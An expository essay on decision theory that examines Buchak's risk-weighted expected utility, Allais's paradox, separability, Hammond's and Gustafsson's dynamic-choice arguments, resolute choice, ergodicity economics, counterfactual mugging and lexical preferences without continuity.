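Expected utility theory can explain someone's caution in a single choice, but the same explanation can have strange results for other choices. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility, and each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the last, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Almost nobody is that cautious.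 A defender of expected utility theory could say that people should accept more small bets, so Rabin's theorem is better evidence about how people choose than about how they should.

Buchak's alternative starts from another way of calculating expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) also sets out. The calculation begins with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Allais's gamble has a 0.99 chance of paying at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of paying $5 million. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble's expected utility is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.09.

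Buchak applies a "risk function" r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU(X) = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least the second outcome, and p₃ is the probability of getting the third. The function r can have any shape as long as r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, the result is the pessimistic officer's rule.

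A more moderate risk function is r(p) = p². Someone who values every dollar equally would then think an even chance of $100 was worth only $25, since 0.5² × 100 = 25. With the same function, Allais's four options come out as follows:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| 11 per cent chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
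| 10 per cent chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |

The certain million now beats the gamble, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million beats the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.11 raises its weight by only 0.0021, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 raises its weight by 0.0199. In general, Buchak's theory can produce the popular answers only if the second increase in weight is larger than the first.

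Economists developed formulas of this type around the 1980s. Buchak uses hers as a theory of what rationality permits. She thinks people may choose their own risk functions, just as they may choose their own utilities, and that expected utility theory is wrong to require r(p) = p for everyone. Since r never falls as p rises, improving someone's chances never makes a prospect worse for them. If r always rises, as p² does, improving their chances always makes it better, so they would bet on heads with Omega.

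### A direction that changes from place to place

In the triangle of prospects, let the corners represent $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Switching from the certain million to the gamble raises the chance of $5 million by 10 percentage points and the chance of nothing by 1 point, and lowers the chance of $1 million by 11 points. Switching from the 11 per cent chance of $1 million to the 10 per cent chance of $5 million changes the probabilities by the same amounts. We can therefore draw both switches as the same arrow, starting from different points. An expected utility maximiser has the same uphill direction everywhere, so it must approve of both switches, reject both or be indifferent to both.

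Someone with the risk function p² need not do this. If w is the chance of nothing and b is the chance of $5 million, the chance of getting at least $1 million is 1 − w, so a prospect is worth

REU = (1 − w)² + b²

In the right-angled version of the triangle, w is on the horizontal axis and b is on the vertical axis, and the corner for "nothing" is at w = 1 and b = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the formula gives the square of a prospect's distance from that corner. The indifference lines are therefore arcs of circles centred there, and the steepest uphill direction from any point is directly away from the corner.

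This explains why the same shift in probabilities can be an improvement from one starting point and a loss from another. Halfway along the first change, avoiding a one-point rise in the chance of getting nothing is worth about 20 times as much as moving one percentage point of probability from $1 million to $5 million. Halfway along the second, it is worth only about twice as much. Both changes add 10 percentage points to the chance of $5 million for each point they add to the chance of nothing, which is too little to make the first change worthwhile but more than enough for the second.

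An agent of this kind dislikes mixing equally good prospects. It values a 70.7 per cent chance of $5 million the same as a certain $1 million, since 2 × 0.707² = 1, but it values a coin toss between the two at only 0.854. This is because the two prospects lie on a circle centred on the "nothing" corner, and the midpoint of the straight line between them lies inside the circle, closer to that corner. The parent with the car, by contrast, prefers a mixture to either of the things mixed. So people who reject independence can have opposite attitudes to mixing.

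### From separate states to a sum

Carlsmith gives an argument for expected utility that shows how the two premises work together. He imagines helping God decide which world to create. The outcomes are whole worlds, and the conversation with God isn't part of any of them, so nobody can feel brave or disappointed because of how they chose.

Suppose God offers two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a world of puppies or a world of corn. The second gives a 20 per cent chance of flowers and an 80 per cent chance of frogs. If we divide both into ten equally likely states, the first has puppies in five states and corn in five, while the second has flowers in two and frogs in eight.

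The main assumption is separability. However you divide the states into two groups, your ranking of what could happen in one group must not depend on what happens in the other. If changing mud to puppies in the first state is an improvement when all the other states have frogs, it must also be an improvement when they all have corn.

Carlsmith then uses a theorem that the philosopher John Broome attributes to the economist Gérard Debreu. We choose some improvement in the first state and call its size 1. We then find an improvement in the second state that would exactly make up for losing the first, and another in the third state that would do the same. By separability, these exchanges remain exact whatever happens in the other states. So we can use the same unit to measure outcomes in every state, and the value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its outcomes in each state. The argument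 also requires outcomes to vary finely enough to allow exact compensation.

This doesn't yet give us expected utility, because the same world might have a different value in different states. But the states are equally likely, so swapping the worlds in any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since we're assuming that only probabilities matter, the swap can't make a difference, so each world has the same value in every state. The second lottery is worth 2u(flowers) + 8u(frogs), and dividing by the number of states gives its expected utility, 0.2u(flowers) + 0.8u(frogs).

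So we don't have to assume at the start that values are linear in probability. But Allais's 100 tickets are also equally likely states. People who make the popular choices violate separability, because their ranking of the prizes on the last 11 tickets depends on the prizes on the other 89. Carlsmith's argument gives them no reason to change their minds unless they already find separability convincing.

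It seems more convincing for states than for ordinary goods. A left shoe is worth more if you also have the right one, because you can wear them together. But only one ticket will be drawn, so you can never use the prizes on two tickets together. Buchak can accept this and still deny that the tickets contribute separately to the value of the whole prospect. The prizes on the other 89 tickets determine whether the safe option guarantees $1 million, and she thinks people may care about this when they compare ways of pursuing their goals.

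In *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, Mononen shows that even a weak form of separability rules out Buchak's theory. The condition concerns two money lotteries with the same list of probabilities but different prizes, except for one prize that has the same probability in both. Replacing this shared prize with one that appears in neither lottery must not change how the two are ranked. Mononen proves that anyone who satisfies this condition and stochastic dominance maximises expected utility, given complete and transitive preferences, a preference for more money and a mild continuity condition.

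Someone with the risk function p² must therefore violate his condition somewhere. Suppose two lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. Two of the prizes have utilities of 3 and 7 in the first lottery and 4 and 5 in the second, and the third prize is the same in both. If the third prize has a utility of 0, the lotteries are worth 16/9 and 17/9, so this person prefers the second. If it has a utility of 10, they are worth 46/9 and 45/9, so this person prefers the first. The risk function gives the worst of the three prizes a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. When the third prize has a utility of 0, the other two are the middle and the best, so the lower of them counts three times as much as the higher. When it has a utility of 10, they are the worst and the middle, and the lower counts less than twice as much as the higher.

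### Steering towards a prospect

Fallenstein thinks it is a bad mistake to defend Allais's choices by saying that the people who make them are steering towards good prospects, not just good outcomes. On her view, preferences between prospects only express which trade-offs someone will accept in pursuing outcomes. The future will contain an outcome, not a probability distribution, so there is no such thing as steering the world towards a distribution.

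Thoma gives another reason for caution about treating prospects as ends. Someone with a strong enough desire for security might prefer $1 for certain to a coin toss that pays $2 or $3, although the toss pays more however it lands. Or suppose you are tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and you can add extra candy for free, but only if the friend on your left wins. You might refuse because you want their prospects to be equal. If such desires count as ends, they can't be criticised as instrumentally irrational. But both choices violate dominance, which even most critics of expected utility accept. Thoma concludes that anyone who wants to defend dominance on instrumental grounds should count only attitudes to outcomes as ends.

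She denies that this is enough to establish separability, and Buchak's theory shows how it can hold without separability. Buchak describes two people who value money equally, agree about the odds and want as much money as they can get. One thinks the best strategy is to seek a good chance of a moderate sum, while the other prefers a small chance of a large one. On Buchak's account, the risk function represents how someone pursues several possible goals when they can't be sure of achieving them all, and it is neither a belief nor a desire. Fallenstein's objection applies to people who want a particular spread of probabilities for its own sake, so it doesn't apply to Buchak's two people, who want only money.

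Fallenstein could still object that such people have no fixed rate of exchange between outcomes. In the triangle, they are like a traveller who always heads directly away from the same city. Her compass bearing depends on where she is, so in one sense she has no consistent direction, but she follows a single rule. Expected utility maximisers keep to one bearing everywhere, which is a stricter kind of consistency than ranking all prospects by one formula.

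Fallenstein's genie could use Buchak's formula, because it chooses once among whole plans. The human would have to specify a risk function as well as a utility for each outcome. But the genie could no longer compare two plans by looking only at the cases in which they differ. For example, it would need to know what the other 89 tickets pay before choosing between the prizes on Allais's last 11.

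## Does keeping to a plan over time require independence?

Fallenstein's genie makes a single choice among complete plans. At the end of her post, she mentions another way to handle decisions spread over time, which is to decide afresh at each moment, taking your predicted later choices into account. She asks which method is right for someone who wants to steer the future in a particular direction, and whether the choice of method makes any difference.

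For an expected utility maximiser it usually makes none. Suppose a lottery pays $1 million with probability 0.89 and otherwise lets you choose between two prizes. The expected utility of a complete plan is

0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.11 × (expected utility of the prize you plan to choose)

The first term is the same for every plan, so the best plan at the start is to choose whichever prize will look better when the time comes. Someone who violates independence can't rely on this, because the plan they like best at the start may include a choice they won't want to make later.

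### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved a result in the opposite direction in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). If an agent always chooses by looking only at what can still happen, and in doing so always carries out the plan that looked best at the start, then its preferences must satisfy independence.

To see why, take any three prospects X, Y and Z, and a decision tree that with probability p lets the agent choose between X and Y, and otherwise gives it Z.

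1. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y when it has only those two options.
2. If it reaches the choice, it can no longer receive Z. It looks only at what can still happen, so it picks X.
3. At the start it has two plans, to pick X or to pick Y. Their prospects are pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z.
4. It will in fact pick X, and it always carries out the plan that looked best. So it must prefer pX + (1 − p)Z.

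If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it can acceptably pick either at the later point, so both plans must be acceptable at the start. The agent therefore always ranks the mixtures in the same order as X and Y.

This argument works only if the agent has a policy for every possible tree, because we have to build a new tree for each choice of X, Y, Z and p. Fallenstein makes a similar assumption about her genie, arguing that we can't rule out that it will face such a situation. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which he regards as an advance on his earlier paper, keeps the unrestricted range of finite trees.

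Sources name the premises differently. The rule that a choice depends only on what can still happen is decision-theoretic consequentialism, which Gustafsson used against the collector who remembered refusing the Fabergé egg. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) contains a summary of Hammond's theorems that the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond called very good. In that summary, this rule is called "consistency", and "consequentialism" is a different condition. It requires acceptable behaviour to lead to the same consequences in any two trees that make the same consequences achievable, whatever their shape. This condition justifies step 4, because it lets us treat the tree as a single choice between two plans.

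Hammond's premises also exclude the collector's preferential gaps. The collector would accept either the egg or the album, and either the album or the egg less a dollar, but he would never take the egg less a dollar when he could have the egg. Suppose he chooses among all three in two steps:

- If he first decides whether to take the egg, and then picks from the other two, the album is acceptable only if the egg less a dollar is too.
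- If he first decides whether to take the egg less a dollar, the egg is acceptable only if the album is too.
- If he first decides whether to take the album, the egg less a dollar is never acceptable, because he would pick the egg over it.

The shape of the tree isn't supposed to matter, so none of the three is acceptable. But Hammond assumes that something always is.

In the discussion of Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this kind of result concerns only how we can describe an agent's behaviour, and doesn't show that the agent should use a complete ranking to compare its options. Grilo agreed, and added that an agent that finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like an agent that finds them equally good. This is true of a single pair of options, but the two agents can choose differently once the egg less a dollar is also an option. To safely keep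 the gaps in his preferences, the collector has to remember what he has turned down, as Thornley proposes, so his choices depend on more than what can still happen.

### Three players in one tree

Suppose a player uses Buchak's risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. She enters a lottery that pays $1 million with probability 0.89. With probability 0.11, she instead chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

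At the start, the plan to take the safe million is worth 1 to her, because it guarantees $1 million. The plan to gamble gives her the risky option from Allais's first choice, which is worth 0.9901, so she prefers the safe plan. But if she reaches the choice, the safe million is still worth 1, while the gamble is now worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so she prefers the gamble. What she does depends on how she deals with her future choices.

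A naive player plans to take the safe million but gambles if she reaches the choice, so she ends up following a plan she rejected at the start. A dealer can also exploit her. If her ticket starts as "gamble", she will pay a small fee before the draw to change it to "safe", and another fee to change it back if she reaches the choice. The coastguard officer lost two fees in the same way.

A sophisticated player predicts that she would gamble, so she knows that entering the lottery without restrictions is worth only 0.9901 to her. Suppose someone offers her a contract that removes the gamble for $5,000. If her utility rises evenly from $0 to $1 million, the contract leaves her with a guaranteed $995,000, worth 0.995, so she signs. She would pay up to $9,900, although she could have had the full million by refusing the contract and taking the safe option if the choice came up.

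A resolute player chooses the safe plan and carries it out. If she reaches the choice, she takes the $1 million even though the gamble now looks better to her. She is certain to get $1 million and pays nothing.

In the triangle of prospects, the safe plan is the "$1 million" corner, and the gamble she might face later is a point on the opposite side. She has only an 11 per cent chance of reaching the choice, so the plan to gamble lies 11 per cent of the way along the straight line from the safe plan to the gamble. She prefers prospects further from the "nothing" corner, and the line first gets slightly closer to that corner and then much further away. The value of the prospects along it therefore falls from 1 to about 0.99, returns to 1 about 22 per cent of the way along, and rises to 1.65 at the gamble.

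If her chance of reaching the choice exceeded about 22 per cent, she would therefore plan to gamble from the start, and all three players would act the same way. For an expected utility maximiser, value changes at a constant rate along any straight line. It can't fall and then rise, so this conflict never occurs.

### Keeping to a plan you no longer like

The theory of resolute choice comes from Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree at the start, chooses the plan that looks best, and carries it out without re-evaluating it along the way. The practical appeal is that the resolute player always gets for free what the sophisticated player pays $5,000 for.

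Ihor Kendiukhov's *On Independence Axiom* (LessWrong, March 2026) uses McClennen's theory to argue that we should give up expected utility theory altogether. He compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove from the other postulates before discovering that geometry works without it. On his reading, Hammond showed that independence follows from two premises, decision-theoretic consequentialism and the requirement that an agent carry out its plans. Carrying out plans is enough to prevent money pumps, so an agent can drop consequentialism and violate independence safely.

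Kendiukhov doesn't think this makes the agent irrational. He points out that people do the same thing whenever they honour a commitment that was worth making but has become burdensome. However, breaking a commitment usually has bad consequences, such as disappointing a friend. The resolute player has no such reason to keep to her plan, because nobody is relying on her and, by assumption, she cares only about the money.

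Thornley replied with an objection from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. If the resolute player still prefers the gamble when she takes the million, she is acting against her own preference, which seems instrumentally irrational. If she no longer prefers it, her preferences have changed, so she hasn't shown that the original ones were safe to have. Another reader thought it odd to condemn money pumps while dropping decision-theoretic consequentialism. When the resolute player turns down the gamble, she ends up with less than she could have had, judged by her preferences at the time, just as someone who falls for a money pump does.

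Kendiukhov answered that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events from the beginning. Such an agent prefers to continue with its plan at every point, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. In his view, the dilemma arises only if we assume that the agent's real preferences at a later point must ignore what might have happened.

This answer makes it harder for agents to share a direction. Suppose a newcomer with the same utilities and risk function as the resolute player is offered the million or the gamble, without any lottery beforehand. She takes the gamble, while the resolute player, facing the same two prospects, takes the million because of an 89 per cent chance that has already been resolved. Fallenstein questioned this kind of difference in the case of the officer who left the bold plan in place at 12:01.

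The resolute player can explain her choice to the newcomer, who would have chosen the same plan at the start of the same lottery. So they rank complete plans in the same way. But for one to take over from the other, they also need to agree on where the plan began. Two expected utility maximisers with the same utilities and beliefs don't need to agree on this, as long as the consequences depend only on what they do from then on.

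According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond thought that people could resolve much of the controversy over independence by working out what follows from an idea that almost nobody questions, that we value acts by their consequences. The resolute player accepts this idea in one sense, since she judges each plan entirely by the money it might bring. She denies only that, partway through a plan, she must judge what remains as if it were a new plan.

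### Gustafsson's sequential dominance argument

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) argues, without assuming that agents carry out their plans, that violating independence is irrational. He relies on two principles. The first is that, at any point you could reach, you shouldn't follow a plan if you prefer the prospect of another plan available there. The second is that there is no possible situation in which rational preferences force you to break a requirement of rationality.

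Applying these principles requires only the player's tree. At the start, she prefers the safe plan, so she shouldn't follow the plan to gamble. If she reaches the choice, she prefers the gamble, so she shouldn't take the million. She would do one or the other, so she breaks the first principle either way, and by the second principle her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson also describes a version of the tree with a fee, in which an agent that predicts its own choices pays for a plan it could have followed for free.

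The resolute player rejects the first principle at the later point, while a sophisticated player would have to reject it at the start. The sophisticated player could say that the safe plan isn't available to her, because she knows she won't carry it out. But only her own later preference would stop her, and the argument is about whether that preference is reasonable.

One could also reject the second principle. Someone who will never face such a lottery might see no reason to change preferences that cause trouble only when facing one. As Fallenstein points out, people can't foresee exactly which choices they will face, so they have a reason to avoid such preferences. But this doesn't show that the preferences are irrational in someone who can foresee every choice.

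The tree doesn't work against everyone who makes Allais's popular choices. The player prefers the tree's gamble to the million when those are her only options, but someone else could be indifferent between them and still prefer Allais's certain million to his gamble, and his 10 per cent chance of $5 million to his 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Gustafsson therefore uses a second tree, which starts with a fair coin toss. After heads, the agent chooses between the certain million less a dollar and Allais's gamble. After tails, it chooses between the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, less a dollar whatever happens, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

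If the agent's preferences are strong enough to be worth a dollar, it pays the dollar both times. We can represent the coin and the lottery as 200 equally likely tickets, 100 for each side of the coin. Without the fees, the two options it picks together pay $1 million on 100 tickets, $5 million on 10 and nothing on 90. The two options it turns down together pay the same amounts on the same numbers of tickets. So the agent has given up a dollar on every ticket for exactly the same chances.

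Buchak defends Allais's choices, but she must agree that this is worse, because she accepts that improving every prize without changing the probabilities makes a prospect better. Her formula does not recommend the losing plan to someone who chooses once for the whole tree. With r(p) = p² and no fees, taking the certain million after heads and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million after tails is worth 0.555² = 0.308. Taking the riskier option both times is worth 0.307, and following Allais's pattern is worth 0.305. A resolute player would therefore take the safer option both times and wouldn't show Allais's pattern in this tree.

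Neither tree proves the whole of independence. The first rules out only reversals, in which the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X. Gustafsson invents a theory that has no reversals but still isn't expected utility theory. It has good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. It scores a prospect by subtracting the chance of a cancelling outcome from the chance of a good one, and counts any negative result as 0. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but mixing either in equal parts with a cancelling outcome gives a score of 0, so the preference becomes a tie.

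To exclude such ties, Gustafsson makes the better option slightly worse. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a very slightly worse version of X to Y. But if it ranked the mixtures with X and Y equally, this small loss would make it prefer the mixture with Y, and the first tree would apply. This step requires transitivity and a stronger dominance principle, and the full argument also needs completeness. At the time, Gustafsson doubted that such arguments could establish completeness, though he tries to do so in his later book. So his case against Allais's choices needs fewer assumptions than his case for the axiom that the VNM theorem requires.

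### Growth rates

Kendiukhov considers Fallenstein's post the most rigorous defence of expected utility on LessWrong. He accepts that independence is almost trivially true for a genie that surveys all possible histories at once, but denies that such a genie is the right ideal for an agent that lives through time and whose decisions have compounding effects.

He concedes too much here. The genie could use Buchak's formula, so choosing only once doesn't make the axiom true. The genie is also much like the resolute player, who surveys the whole tree and chooses once. Fallenstein's case for independence depends on a further assumption in the bet with Omega, that what you would choose if you knew Omega was still there should guide you before you know. This means your plan should match the choice you would make afresh later, which is what Hammond's premises require and the resolute player denies.

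Kendiukhov's alternative comes from ergodicity economics, which the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have developed. Its proponents object to averaging over possible outcomes when a single person makes a long series of bets. Suppose you repeatedly bet everything you own on a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Your expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but a win and a loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If you start with $100,000 and play 100 rounds, your expected wealth is about $13 million, while the typical result, with 50 wins and 50 losses, is about $515. The average is high because of a few very unlikely winning streaks.

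Ergodicity economists recommend maximising the rate at which your wealth grows over time. When gains and losses are proportional to your wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of your wealth. When they are fixed amounts, it means maximising expected wealth. Kendiukhov infers that the right utility function depends on the process you are in, and that independence forbids this. He also thinks someone who follows this approach is safe from money pumps, because they choose a strategy for the whole process and keep to it.

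A reader replied that agents who satisfy independence also keep to their plans. To support his argument, Kendiukhov would need an example in which the ergodic agent keeps to a plan that it would abandon if it re-evaluated the plan midway, and he hadn't given one.

Another reader argued that a fixed utility function can produce all the behaviour in question. Someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth would refuse the coin bet above. With $100,000, they would accept a coin bet that gains $50 or loses $40, because a logarithm is almost a straight line over such small amounts. Their preferences stay the same and satisfy independence, even though their strategy changes with the circumstances. Kendiukhov answered that the two approaches lead to different choices when fixed bets are large, since the ergodic agent then ignores risk and the other doesn't. The reader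 thought this counted against the ergodic agent, who could lose half their wealth on one bet and damage the growth they were trying to maximise.

The disagreement is clearest for a single bet. If you have $100, gaining $50 or losing $40 leaves you with $150 or $60, and gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent leaves you with the same amounts, with the same probabilities. But the ergodic rule accepts the bet as part of a process with fixed dollar amounts, where it gains $5 on average, and rejects it as part of a process with percentages, where wealth would shrink.

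Kendiukhov says that the ergodic agent's preferences concern more than the distribution of its final wealth. If outcomes are amounts of money, this breaks Fallenstein's earlier premise that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Kendiukhov considers it trivial to include the process in the outcome, but by Fallenstein's definition the process belongs there if the agent cares about it. Kendiukhov's example would then no longer show that the agent violates independence.

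### How badly can a sophisticated player do?

Kendiukhov originally wrote that sophisticated agents were immune to money pumps too, because they never form a plan they later abandon. Thornley corrected him. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it knows in advance which choices it will face and still pays for something it could have kept for free. The player who spends $5,000 on a contract does this. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note to the post, so resolute choice is his only remaining defence of agents that violate independence.

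Another reply used a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who can read his intentions will rescue him only if the traveller will pay him $100 once they reach the city. A sophisticated traveller knows that he won't want to pay once he is safe, so the driver would leave him behind. If he values his life at $1 million, he will therefore pay someone up to $999,999 to arrange for him to get $100.01 back if he pays the driver. A resolute traveller would simply pay the $100.

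The reader then imagined someone repeatedly taking the money, offering the traveller two cents for not paying the driver, and charging him another fortune to reverse the incentive. Another commenter objected that this endless version works only if the traveller keeps failing to expect the next offer, and that anyone who is wrong often enough loses money. The reader agreed, but the traveller needs no false beliefs to make the first payment.

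### Paying when you have already lost

Parfit's driver rewards the traveller for what he will do later. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a reliable predictor of people's behaviour, rewards you for what you would have done if a coin had landed the other way. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $50. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The question is whether to pay once the coin has landed tails.

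If you look only at what can still happen, you refuse, because paying costs you $50. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, you would have compared an even chance of gaining $1 million or losing $50 with getting nothing for certain. Updateless agents follow the policy that looks best from before the toss, even after they have seen how the coin landed, so they pay.

In a 2022 comment that Kendiukhov considers one of the most important on the subject, Scott Garrabrant argued that every argument for utility he knows of implicitly assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. Agents that can examine and revise themselves would not want to work this way, because before the toss they would rather be the kind of agent that pays. If they keep caring about those worlds, the usual arguments for independence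 lose their force.

An updateless agent prefers keeping $50 to losing it, yet before the toss it prefers the policy that loses $50 after tails. This doesn't violate independence, which applies only when the two options being compared are each mixed with the same third prize. Here that would mean both policies had the same prospect after heads. But the policy that loses $50 after tails brings $1 million after heads, while the other brings nothing, because the agent's choice after tails affects what it would have got after heads.

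One reply to Kendiukhov makes this point in general terms. An updateless agent may violate independence if we look only at what it does after an observation, but it can still satisfy the axiom when it chooses a policy, and so have a utility function. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, replied that the theory came partly from asking what happens when we drop independence. His original account nevertheless used expected utility to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, though he described this as a temporary placeholder. He considers the problem still open.

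So counterfactual mugging is a case against decision-theoretic consequentialism, but not against independence. An agent that maximises expected utility over policies pays Omega. So does one that ranks policies by Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², because if we treat the $50 as negligible, it values paying at a quarter of the value of $1 million and refusing at nothing. Both agents are updateless, but only the first satisfies independence. Garrabrant's point weakens Hammond's argument that the second agent has made a mistake, but it doesn't give that agent a new reason to reject independence.

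This also answers Fallenstein's question about whether the two methods differ. They lead an expected utility maximiser to the same choices as long as the consequences of each choice depend only on what the agent does from then on. When someone else responds to what the agent would have done in a different situation, the methods can lead to different choices, and choosing one complete plan then gives the better result by the agent's original standards.

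### Can a direction change over time?

All three players in the lottery kept the same utilities and risk function throughout, but people also change what they care about. Suppose a lifeboat is at a southern station on Monday, with a storm due on Wednesday. On Monday the officer assigns a value of 10 to having the boat in the north during the storm and 0 to having it in the south. On Tuesday he reverses these values. Each move of the boat lowers the total value by 1.

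If he doesn't foresee the change, he moves the boat north on Monday and back again on Tuesday. The boat ends up where it started, and he has paid 2. Leaving it alone would have scored 0 instead of −2 by Monday's values and 10 instead of 8 by Tuesday's. He does worse by both standards, even though his preferences satisfied all four VNM axioms on each day.

If he does foresee the change, he has a reason on Monday to work against his Tuesday self. He could move the boat and pay 5 to have it chained in place, which scores 4 by Monday's values and −6 by Tuesday's. His Monday and Tuesday selves are then opponents, like Alice's AI and Carol's. A reader of Fallenstein's post asked whether changes in your utility function matter if what you most prefer rarely changes. Rare changes give the officer fewer chances to waste money, but even one change can give him reason to work against his later self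 if he foresees it.

The VNM axioms allow an agent's tastes to change over time, because they concern only its preferences at one time. Hammond's premises rule out such changes, because they require the agent to treat the rest of a decision tree exactly as it would if that part were the whole tree, and it can't do this if its tastes have changed on the way.

A plan can change without a change of direction. If the officer moves the boat back because a new forecast puts the storm in the south, he still wants the same thing and has only learned how to get it. He could also have wanted all along to have the boat in the north on Mondays and in the south on Tuesdays. Dates are features of the world, so an outcome can include where the boat is on each day, and the officer would want the same outcome on both days.

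But "the boat should be wherever I want it now" has the same problem as the goals that mentioned "thisAgent". It gives one direction on Monday and another on Tuesday. To get a single direction, the officer has to replace "now" with something that means the same on both days. For example, he could want the boat to be wherever the officer on duty during the storm would want it. If he knows that he will be on duty and will still prefer the south then, he leaves the boat where it is on Monday and has no reason to move it on Tuesday.

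## What if some goals outrank others absolutely?

An agent can rank every prospect, satisfy independence and never change its tastes, yet still hold that no gain in one goal makes up for any loss in another. The continuity axiom rules out such preferences. Fallenstein adopts the axiom for convenience, but she doesn't think steering in a consistent direction requires it.

She does think people satisfy continuity in everyday life. If you prefer $50 to $40, continuity requires that you accept some probability of dying today, perhaps an extremely small one, to get the larger sum. People make this kind of trade when they drive an extra mile to save $10, cross the street for a $10 bill, or don't call a doctor after every sneeze.

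Fallenstein's harder case is someone who wants to save lives, but would not save any number of them if doing so added even the smallest probability that infinitely many people will be tortured forever. This preference violates continuity, but she sees no good argument that such a person lacks a coherent direction.

### A second goal that only breaks ties

Suppose a human gives the genie these preferences, and there are three possible outcomes. In the best, B, all 100 people on the ship survive. In the middle one, M, they all die. In the worst, W, the infinite torture happens. The genie minimises the chance of W, and considers the chance of B only if two plans have exactly the same chance of W. It has three plans:

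| Plan | Chances of B, M and W | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rescue | (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) | 0.999 |
| Slow rescue | (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) | 0.999 |
| No rescue | (0, 0.9991, 0.0009) | 0.9991 |

The genie leaves everyone to drown because this lowers the chance of torture by 1 in 10,000. If it had only the two rescues to choose from, it would pick the fast one.

The utilities in the last column come from comparing M with gambles between B and W, as in the proof of the VNM theorem. M is better than any gamble with some chance of W but worse than B for certain, so the dividing point is at a probability of 1 for B, even though no gamble is exactly as good as M. This gives B and M a utility of 1 and W a utility of 0, so a prospect's expected utility is its chance of avoiding torture.

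In the triangle, the lines of equal expected utility run parallel to the side between B and M. The genie's main arrow, (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), points straight away from W. A second arrow, (1/2, −1/2, 0), points along the lines towards B. The genie approves of any move that goes forward along the main arrow, however far it goes backward along the second. The second arrow matters only for moves exactly along one of the lines.

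The genie therefore has an ordered list of directions, ranks all the prospects, and is never indifferent between two different points in the triangle. The new coastguard officer who couldn't decide between two utility functions also had two directions, but neither took priority, so he left some prospects unranked.

### Preferences that survive small changes

Fallenstein finds an ordinary direction in such preferences by setting aside any that a tiny change in the probabilities could reverse. She defines X as "much better than" Y, written X ≫ Y, if there is some ε > 0 such that

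X′ ≻ Y′ for every X′ within ε of X and every Y′ within ε of Y.

In the example, not rescuing at all is much better than the fast rescue. Their chances of W differ by 0.0001, so the genie keeps its preference if each chance changes by less than half of that. The fast rescue is better than the slow one, but not much better, because the slightest increase in the fast rescue's chance of W would reverse the preference.

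Her theorem assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function u such that X ≫ Y exactly when EU(X) > EU(Y). So the "much better than" relation (≫) satisfies independence and continuity, even if the original preferences violate continuity. Unless the agent is indifferent between all prospects, u assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

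The proof in her *Math appendix* can't swap outcomes for gambles that are exactly as good, because there may be none. It uses gambles on either side of the dividing point instead:

1. Let each outcome's utility be its dividing point. A gamble with a slightly lower chance of B is no better than the outcome, and one with a slightly higher chance is no worse. At the ends of the scale, where the chance can't go any lower or higher, use W or B itself.
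2. Suppose EU(X) > EU(Y). Swap every outcome in X for a gamble just below its dividing point, and every outcome in Y for one just above. By independence, the first set of swaps doesn't improve X and the second doesn't make Y worse.
3. If the adjustments are small enough, the gamble that replaces X still has a higher chance of B than the one that replaces Y, so X ≻ Y.
4. A small change to the probabilities in X and Y changes their expected utilities only slightly. The preference therefore survives, and X ≫ Y.
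5. Now suppose EU(X) ≤ EU(Y). Moving a little probability to W in X, or to B in Y, makes the inequality strict. By step 3, the agent then prefers the altered Y to the altered X, so X was not much better than Y.

An agent without continuity therefore still prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. When two prospects tie, u doesn't determine how the agent chooses between them.

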